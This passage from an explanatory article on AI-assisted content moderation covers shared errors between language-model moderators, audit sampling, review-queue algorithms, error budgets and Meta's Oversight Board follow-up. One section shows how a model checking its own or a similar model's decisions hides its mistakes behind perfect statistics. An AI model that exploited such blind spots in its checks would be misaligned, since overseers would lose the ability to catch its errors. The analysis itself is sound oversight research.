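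A language model can apply the same text to every post, while two reviewers may read a vague rule differently. But small changes to the instructions can affect the model's errors. Hu found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction of error in 4 of 12 tests, all with Gemma or OLMo. A model's mistakes can also be more uniform than people's. If reviewers disagree about a phrase, some innocent posts stay up, but a model that misunderstands it may remove them all.

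The benefit to reviewers is easier to accept, because many spend their days looking at violent and sexual material, and every post a model handles is one a person needn't see. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur on the dilemma that people object when human moderators are traumatised, but also object to the loss of jobs and accountability when AI replaces them. Heer also quotes the Guardian's report that some of Meta's teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Those cuts spare people from harmful material, but they also leave fewer people to notice when a model is wrong.

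### When models check each other

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its model catches 800 of these and misses the other 200, which use coded language. It also removes 100 innocent posts in a dialect that it misreads. Fifty of the innocent authors appeal.

The table compares three ways of checking these decisions. In the first, people check them and are always right. In the second, a similar model repeats 90% of the first model's mistakes and adds none of its own. In the third, the first model checks its own decisions and repeats all of its mistakes.

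| | People who are always right | Similar model | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals, out of 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured precision | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| Measured recall | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| Measured share of remaining posts that break the rules | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Wrong labels if the checks become training data | 0 | 270 | 300 |

The platform makes the same 300 mistakes in every column. In the last column, every published statistic is perfect because the model's reviews match its original decisions on the coded posts and the posts in dialect. The statistics would still be perfect if the model began to miss 400 coded posts instead of 200.

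Shared errors also bias prevalence estimates downward, whereas labelling mistakes usually inflate them because views of permitted posts vastly outnumber views of violating ones. If the labelling model has already removed every post it classifies as a violation, it will find none in the sample, and reported prevalence will drop to zero.

Hidden errors may persist without growing. If the platform retrains the model on the 300 wrong labels, the model may keep making the same mistakes. A feedback loop would also require the wrong labels to create new errors, for example by training the model to flag more kinds of post in the dialect. Glickman and Sharot's experiment shows that a model can exaggerate a small bias in noisy labels, but no public evidence shows this happening among a platform's language models.

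Some pairs of models share more mistakes than others. Asking the same model again helps little, since Hu found that repeated runs gave almost identical error rates. But Llama and OLMo err in opposite directions, so each could catch many of the other's mistakes.

Stronger models from different companies may be more alike. To check the labels in Safety-Flag, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.89 and 0.87 against the original labels and 0.92 against each other. With equal numbers of harmful and innocent items, they would have disagreed with the labels on about 8 and 10 items, and with each other on about 6. Both models must therefore have disagreed with the labels on about 6 of the same items, whereas unrelated errors would overlap on fewer than one. The labels may have been wrong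 on those items, but if they were right, neither model would have caught the other's mistake.

People share errors too, as when Meta upheld the removal of the Colombian police cartoon on appeal. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that misleading feedback from annotators can change a model's correct verdict from hateful to harmless or the reverse, and that the easier direction depends on the model. So adding a person helps only if that person judges the post well and independently.

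At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, but the company has not promised the same for appeals over single posts. According to heise online, the models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If models take over the appeals over single posts, Meta will lose a source of labels that could correct the models' mistakes.

In March 2026, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next one, Meta reported that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10%–0.11% of views to 0.07%–0.08%, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The models may well have found more of it. But if similar models labelled the sample used to measure prevalence, part of the fall could be violations missed in both enforcement and labelling. Meta doesn't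 say in its overview who or what labelled the sample. It did report a rise in violent content, so the new methods at least don't hide every increase.

Pinterest separates its labelling model from the models that enforce its rules. For labelling, the enforcement models' scores only help choose which posts to sample, and the labels never lead to a removal. Before using the labelling model for a policy, Pinterest compares its results with the majority of three human labels per item. People also continue to check a random part of the daily sample, where they can find mistakes that the labelling and enforcement models share.

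## Which designs keep a moderation system from drifting?

Pinterest's random checks can reveal mistakes that its models share, but people can read only a small part of what users post. A platform therefore has to choose between reviews that prevent harm today and reviews that give its software better labels for later. Researchers have proved that some ways of choosing work well in simplified mathematical models, but there are published results from real platforms for far fewer designs.

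### Which posts deserve a review

Lykouris and Weng model a platform where posts arrive one at a time. Each post has a type, which stands for everything the software can detect about it, such as a sensitive word. It also has a cost, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. The software detects only the type, whereas a reviewer sees the true cost. Posts of the same type can have different costs, so the software would misjudge some posts even if it had the average cost for every type.

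The software handles each new post in four steps:

1. It estimates the hourly loss from keeping a post of this type (the average harm, counting benign posts as zero) and from removing it (the average benefit lost, counting harmful posts as zero).
2. It keeps or removes the post, whichever has the smaller expected loss. Call that loss r.
3. It multiplies r by ℓ, the number of hours for which people will go on viewing the post. The result is the loss that an immediate review would avoid.
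4. It sends the post to reviewers if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, a proxy for the delay that one more post would cause. β sets how much delay the platform will accept to avoid a given loss.

Suppose harmful posts do 1 unit of harm an hour, innocent ones do 1 unit of good, people view both for 1,000 hours, and β is 0.02. If half the posts of a type are harmful, r is 0.5, and the platform sends a new one to reviewers if ten or fewer posts are already waiting. If 95% are harmful, the software removes them, r is 0.05, and the platform sends a new one for review only if no more than one post is already waiting. The rule becomes stricter when many posts are waiting, and on a quiet night reviewers get posts they would normally never see.

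Most platforms instead review posts whose scores fall between two fixed thresholds, which can waste reviewers' time on posts where a mistake hardly matters. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 of harm and half do 0.1 of good. Their average is on the borderline, but r is only 0.05. Now suppose 90% of the posts of another type do 1 of good and 10% do 5 of harm. The average post is clearly benign, but keeping them all causes 0.5 of avoidable harm per post, so reviewing one is worth ten times as much as reviewing a post of the first type.

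Lykouris and Weng measure each rule's regret, its extra loss compared with an idealised planner who has the same reviewers but little or no waiting. If software decides everything or reviewers see every post, regret can grow in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. A fixed band does no better in the worst case, because all the posts that arrive may fall outside it. With the queue rule, regret grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts circulate for 100 times as long, the bound rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. No deterministic rule of the usual kind can improve on the square root. The queue rule also did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignored the queue.

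### Collecting the labels that matter

The discussion so far assumes that the software is given how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice, it has to estimate this from reviewers' labels, which it gets only for the posts it sends them. A common approach, called optimism, is to treat a review of each uncertain type as being as valuable as the data allow. If this overestimates the value, the extra reviews soon correct the estimate.

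Lykouris and Weng prove that optimism can fail here. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but a video circulates for 1/96 as long as a text post. When the first videos arrive, many text posts are already waiting. Even on the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video prevents less harm than reviewing a text post, so the text queue stays longer and reviewers always work on that one. The software almost certainly never gets a label for a video, so it estimates the videos' average harm as zero and leaves them all up.

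Of every 1,000 videos, 950 harmful ones therefore stay online. A system with an accurate estimate of the harm rate would also skip reviews, but it would remove all 1,000 videos, including 50 innocent ones. The optimistic system is right to skip reviews but wrong to leave the videos up, and without reviews it gets no evidence to correct that error.

The remedy is a second queue that holds one post at a time. A post enters if this queue is empty and the labels so far leave real doubt about whether posts of its type do more harm than good. Reviewers take this post before any other. The limit on the number of these reviews grows with the logarithm of time, so it only doubles between the millionth period and the trillionth. An urgent threat may have to wait behind a post chosen to provide a label, but only behind one at a time. In the long run, regret approaches the level it would have reached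 if the software had started with the correct net harm for each type of post. In simulations, this version beat optimism alone.

A real platform has too many types of posts to learn about each one separately. Another version of the algorithm applies what it learns from one post to others with similar features, and counts waiting posts in groups with similar review times. If it counted only posts of exactly the same type, nearly every queue would look empty and the platform would send reviewers far too much.

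This version assumes that expected losses are a weighted sum of a post's features, which is too simple for a neural network. In *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate a neural network's uncertainty with less computation. They keep a set of variations on one model and use a random combination of them for each decision, so choices vary most where the variations disagree. They proved that this works for linear models and tested it on larger ones, including GPT-based models, but their method has no review queue.

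Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge correctly, but experiments on people who see a model's answer contradict this. They also let the number of posts and reviewers change over time, but keep the harmfulness of each type of post fixed. Once the software reaches high confidence about a word, the second queue stops collecting labels for it. If people then start to use the word as a coded insult, the algorithm has no mechanism designed to detect the change.

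### Random audit samples

A random audit sample can catch such a change because the platform draws a new one every week. Every post has some chance of review, whatever its score. As when it measures prevalence, the platform can review suspicious posts at a higher rate and correct for that with weights, so a reviewed post that had a one-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 posts.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts in a week and its reviewers check 2,600 of them:

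| Group | Posts | Checked | Violations found | Each stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by software | 2,000 | 200 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Left up, middling score | 8,000 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Left up, low score | 990,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 495 | 990 |

The software caught an estimated 1,800 of 3,190 violations, a recall of 56%. Without the weights, it would seem to have caught 180 of 202, or 89%.

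The estimate is still rough, because it relies heavily on two posts. Allowing for chance alone, the low-scoring group could contain anywhere from about 120 to 3,600 violations, and recall could be anywhere from 31% to 78%. If reviewers checked 20,000 low-scoring posts and found 20 violations, the range for recall would narrow to between 48% and 64%. At half a minute each, the extra 18,000 checks would take 150 hours. The work would be dull but rarely distressing, since only about 18 of those posts would break a rule.

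Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside reviewers for separate labelling wastes their time when the queue is long. This is a fair criticism of using audits to collect training data, but audits also measure errors that reviewers can't detect from the main queue.

The same weights can correct the training data, because even a tiny random chance of review supplies some labels for low-scoring posts. But a single mislabelled post may then count 495 times, so engineers often cap the weights, which makes the model more stable but adds a small bias.

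A platform can check a removed post without putting it back online, so audits of removals expose only the reviewer to harm. A post the software left up may do harm until a reviewer checks it, but it would also have stayed up without the audit.

### Classifiers that disagree

Large platforms run several classifiers on the same post, and their scores may conflict. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (Garcelon, Avadhanula and colleagues, 2021), a study led by researchers at Meta, treats this as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Here the options are posts, and the result is the severity a reviewer finds.

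The ideal weight for each classifier is proportional to α/σ², where α measures how strongly its score responds to real severity and σ measures its random error. If two classifiers respond equally but one has twice the random error, it gets a quarter of the weight. Suppose the more reliable one scores post A at 0.8 and post B at 0.5, while the other scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. A simple average ranks B first, 0.70 to 0.55. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A ranks first, 0.70 to 0.58.

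The algorithm has to learn α from reviewed posts, but posts that a classifier overrated by chance are more likely to reach the top of the list, so they are overrepresented among those reviewed. Garcelon and colleagues therefore send reviewers a random batch in a small share of rounds and estimate α from those batches alone. The total loss compared with the ideal weights grows with the number of rounds to the power of two-thirds. With a thousand times as many rounds, the total loss is about a hundred times as large, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of ten.

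When scores rise in proportion to severity and the amount of random error is known, the algorithm can correct for the lucky scores without random batches, and the loss grows even more slowly. Garcelon and colleagues report that their experiments support the theory. The experiments included a content review problem based on real data but were not live trials.

Meta later described a production system of this kind. According to Lykouris and Weng, the 2022 design by Avadhanula and colleagues sent a post to reviewers if its expected harm fell between two thresholds, and used optimism alone to learn that harm. If so, it had the weakness in the video example, though this doesn't show that any type of post at Meta went unlabeled. Meta has since begun to replace many of these reviews with language models, so the 2022 system is more useful as history of the field than as a description of what Meta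 does now.

### Fixed error budgets

Another approach is to decide in advance how many errors are acceptable, then look for a threshold that stays within that limit. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies this to fully automated decisions, where nobody can check uncertain cases. The paper sets a limit on the share of allowed items that turn out to be harmful, and the system blocks whatever it can't safely allow.

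Their preferred method, called Learn Then Test, needs a fresh sample of labelled items. It tries a list of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand. For each one, it counts the items that the system would allow and the harmful ones among them, then calculates how likely it would be to find so few harmful items if their true share of allowed items equalled the budget. If the probability is 10% or less, it certifies the threshold and tries the next. Otherwise it stops, and the system uses the most permissive threshold certified so far. With a budget of 5%, certifying a threshold requires at least 45 allowed items in the sample, even if none is harmful, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%.

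Messoudi and Mansar compared this with two simpler methods in 282 cases, which combined several models, data sets and budgets:

| How the threshold was chosen | Cases with a result to check | Over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the model's score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% |
| Picking the best threshold that met the budget in the sample | 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% |

The second method fails about half the time because it leaves no margin below the limit, so a little bad luck puts it over. Learn Then Test leaves a margin, but in 129 cases it found no threshold it could certify. At the 5% budget, it found none for 37 of the 47 combinations of model and data set. It isn't always stricter, though. On one set of prompts, with a 15% budget, it raised the share of harmless items a model allowed from 69% to 97% and still met the budget.

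The moderation data were prompts written for language models, and between 44% and 67% of them were harmful. On a platform where one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, allowing everything would satisfy a 5% budget. A useful budget has to be below the base rate, which is 0.1% here. A budget of 0.05% would require a sample of about 4,600 allowed posts with no violations.

A platform also can't block every post when no threshold passes the test. It would make more sense to apply the test to removals. If all 45 removals in a sample were correct, the test would certify a precision of at least 95%. Other removals could wait for a human reviewer. Either way, the guarantee holds only if future posts resemble the sample, so the platform would have to repeat the test as language changes.

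### Targets that conflict

None of these methods helps if the platform is pursuing the wrong goal. A platform can at least make its priorities visible by stating how bad it considers each kind of error. If a company announces that it treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed scammer, people can argue about the number, which they can't do when the ratio is implicit in a threshold.

A platform that sets targets instead of weighting each kind of error needs at least one target for precision and one for recall, and software alone may be unable to meet both. In the first example of a million posts, none of the three thresholds reached 80% on both measures. Having people check the posts flagged at the middle threshold would solve the problem if they judged well and the platform could accept the delay.

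After Meta misjudged a post about a human rights defender in Peru, the Oversight Board recommended a paired measure of this kind, a yearly study of how often Meta misses veiled threats against such people and how often it wrongly removes political speech. Meta replied that accuracy is hard to assess when a threat depends on local context, and at the end of 2025 it was still considering whether to study a sample of cases.

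Limits for each language or group prevent a good average from hiding bad results for a minority, but the limits can conflict too. Suppose a classifier is equally good in two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 2% | 0.5% |
| Violations caught | 80% | 80% |
| Innocent posts flagged | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

Innocent people face the same risk of being wrongly flagged in both languages, yet a removal in language B is three times as likely to be wrong. To raise precision in language B to 89% at the same recall, the platform would have to cut wrongful flags to about 0.05% of innocent posts. Raising the threshold could achieve that precision, but the platform would then catch less than 80% of the abuse. A platform can't equalise precision, recall and the wrongful-flag rate across languages unless the base rates match or the classifier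 is perfect, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters most. Checking the limits with an audit of 2,600 posts in each of the EU's 24 official languages would also take 62,400 checks.

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) proposes controllers that balance several goals by continuously adjusting a mix of interventions as the state of the platform changes. They achieved the lowest overall losses in two simulated scenarios and helped the platform recover much better from a sudden outside shock. But they depend on accurate measurements. If a platform measured abuse by counting what its classifier found, the count would fall when people switched to coded language that the classifier missed, and the controller would reduce its interventions. The measurements would need to come from random audits.

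### Appeals that correct the cause

A successful appeal restores one post, but the mistake may also be in a matching bank, on other users' records and in the training data. The platform can then recheck the bank entry, cancel every strike given for posting the same image, including those of users who never appealed, and correct the wrong labels before the next retraining.

Meta has adopted a related safeguard for its banks. When an entry matches an unusually large number of posts, Meta pauses enforcement while staff review it. If they find the picture breaks no rule, they remove it from the bank. If they don't finish the review within a target time, Meta permanently stops enforcing the entry. This safeguard could have helped with the Colombian police cartoon and, unlike the appeals circuit breaker, it works even if few users appeal.

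Matches surge when people repost a harmless joke, but also when they repost a video of a massacre, and a pause would leave that video up while it is spreading fastest. People who wanted to spread it could try to trigger a pause by uploading many copies. Meta shared its guidance with the Board in confidence, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a surge, how long reviews may take or whether the most severe material is exempt.

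Using appeals as training labels creates another way to manipulate the system. Suppose software wrongly removes 1,000 innocent posts, 200 of the users who posted them appeal, and reviewers grant 95% of these appeals, producing 190 useful corrections. Meanwhile, spammers appeal 10,000 correct removals, and reviewers wrongly grant 5%, producing 500 false corrections. As a result, 72% of the labels from successful appeals are wrong.

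If a second reviewer checks each successful appeal with the same accuracy, the false corrections fall to 25 while the useful ones fall only to about 180, so 12% of the remaining corrections are wrong. The benefit is smaller if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The platform could also limit how many labels any one account can contribute, though this would somewhat disadvantage innocent people whose posts are repeatedly removed by mistake.

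### Who reviews the post, and what they see

Reviewers who can't see the model's score have to judge independently. A platform that wants a fair test of its model should therefore hide the score, as Google's researchers did when they tested their video models.

Reviewers should still see the score in some cases, because hints also helped Google's reviewers find violations, but a platform could hide it for appeals, audits and a random share of ordinary cases. If reviewers confirmed 90% of flags when they saw the score and 75% when they didn't, seeing the score would change about 15 decisions in every 100. A second, independent review of a removed post exposes another person to material that may be violent or sexual, which is a good reason to review only a sample.

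Reviewers should still see the context. After a case about a poem on political protests in Argentina, the Board recommended that moderators see every image in a post even if the system flags only one. Meta was in the early stages of considering the recommendation at the end of 2025.

Routing posts by dialect addresses a different source of bad labels, reviewers who misunderstand what they read. Meta's system for Arabic is in use but has no published results. A proper test would route a random share of Palestinian posts under the old system, then have Palestinian experts judge the decisions from both systems without knowing who made each one.

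Routing can also fail when a platform combines reports. Some of Meta's bullying rules apply only if the target complains. If many people report a post, Meta uses one report to represent them all, and if that report came from a bystander, Meta may wrongly leave the post up. The Board asked Meta to select the report most likely to have come from the target. Meta agreed to do this in part and was still looking for a workable method.

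### What Meta has adopted from the Oversight Board

By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Board, according to Turner. The appendix to that report lists 30 about enforcement that were active in the second half of the year. Meta marked seven as complete, 13 as in progress and nine as long-term, and will do no more on the last. These are some of the recommendations that could reduce lasting errors:

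| Recommendation | Status | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly remove mistaken entries from matching banks | Complete | Pauses enforcement when matches surge |
| Use trends in overturned decisions to adjust enforcement | Complete | Built an internal dashboard |
| Audit training data for videos supporting banned groups in armed conflicts | Complete | Found a broad range of countries and violations |
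| Detect surges in wrongful removals over banned symbols | In progress | Early assessment |
| Publish the accuracy of hate speech enforcement by language or region | In progress | Launched a first version of a new precision measure |
| Give priority to appeals that claim an exception to a rule | Long-term | Still assessing whether it can |
| Use data on users it has often wrongly penalised to improve enforcement for everyone | Long-term | More work planned for 2026 |

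Of the seven recommendations marked complete, Meta says it implemented six only in part. One asked Meta to notify Instagram users when it puts a warning screen over their posts. Meta closed that recommendation while acknowledging that it doesn't explicitly notify them.

The audit of training data is the only one of the seven that Meta says it implemented fully. The audit checked whether the examples covered enough languages, dialects, regions and conflicts, and Meta says it worked to fill gaps it had already identified. But varied examples can still have wrong labels, as BSR suspected the Arabic data did. In its summary, Meta doesn't mention whether anyone relabelled a sample.

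Meta has made more progress on protecting particular users than on correcting the errors that made protection necessary. It now automatically reassesses the list of accounts that get extra review because of past mistakes, and considers removing those that often break the rules. The Board had also asked it to use those mistakes to find other users with the same problem and to improve its ordinary enforcement. Meta has not finished that work, which would also help users who aren't on any list.
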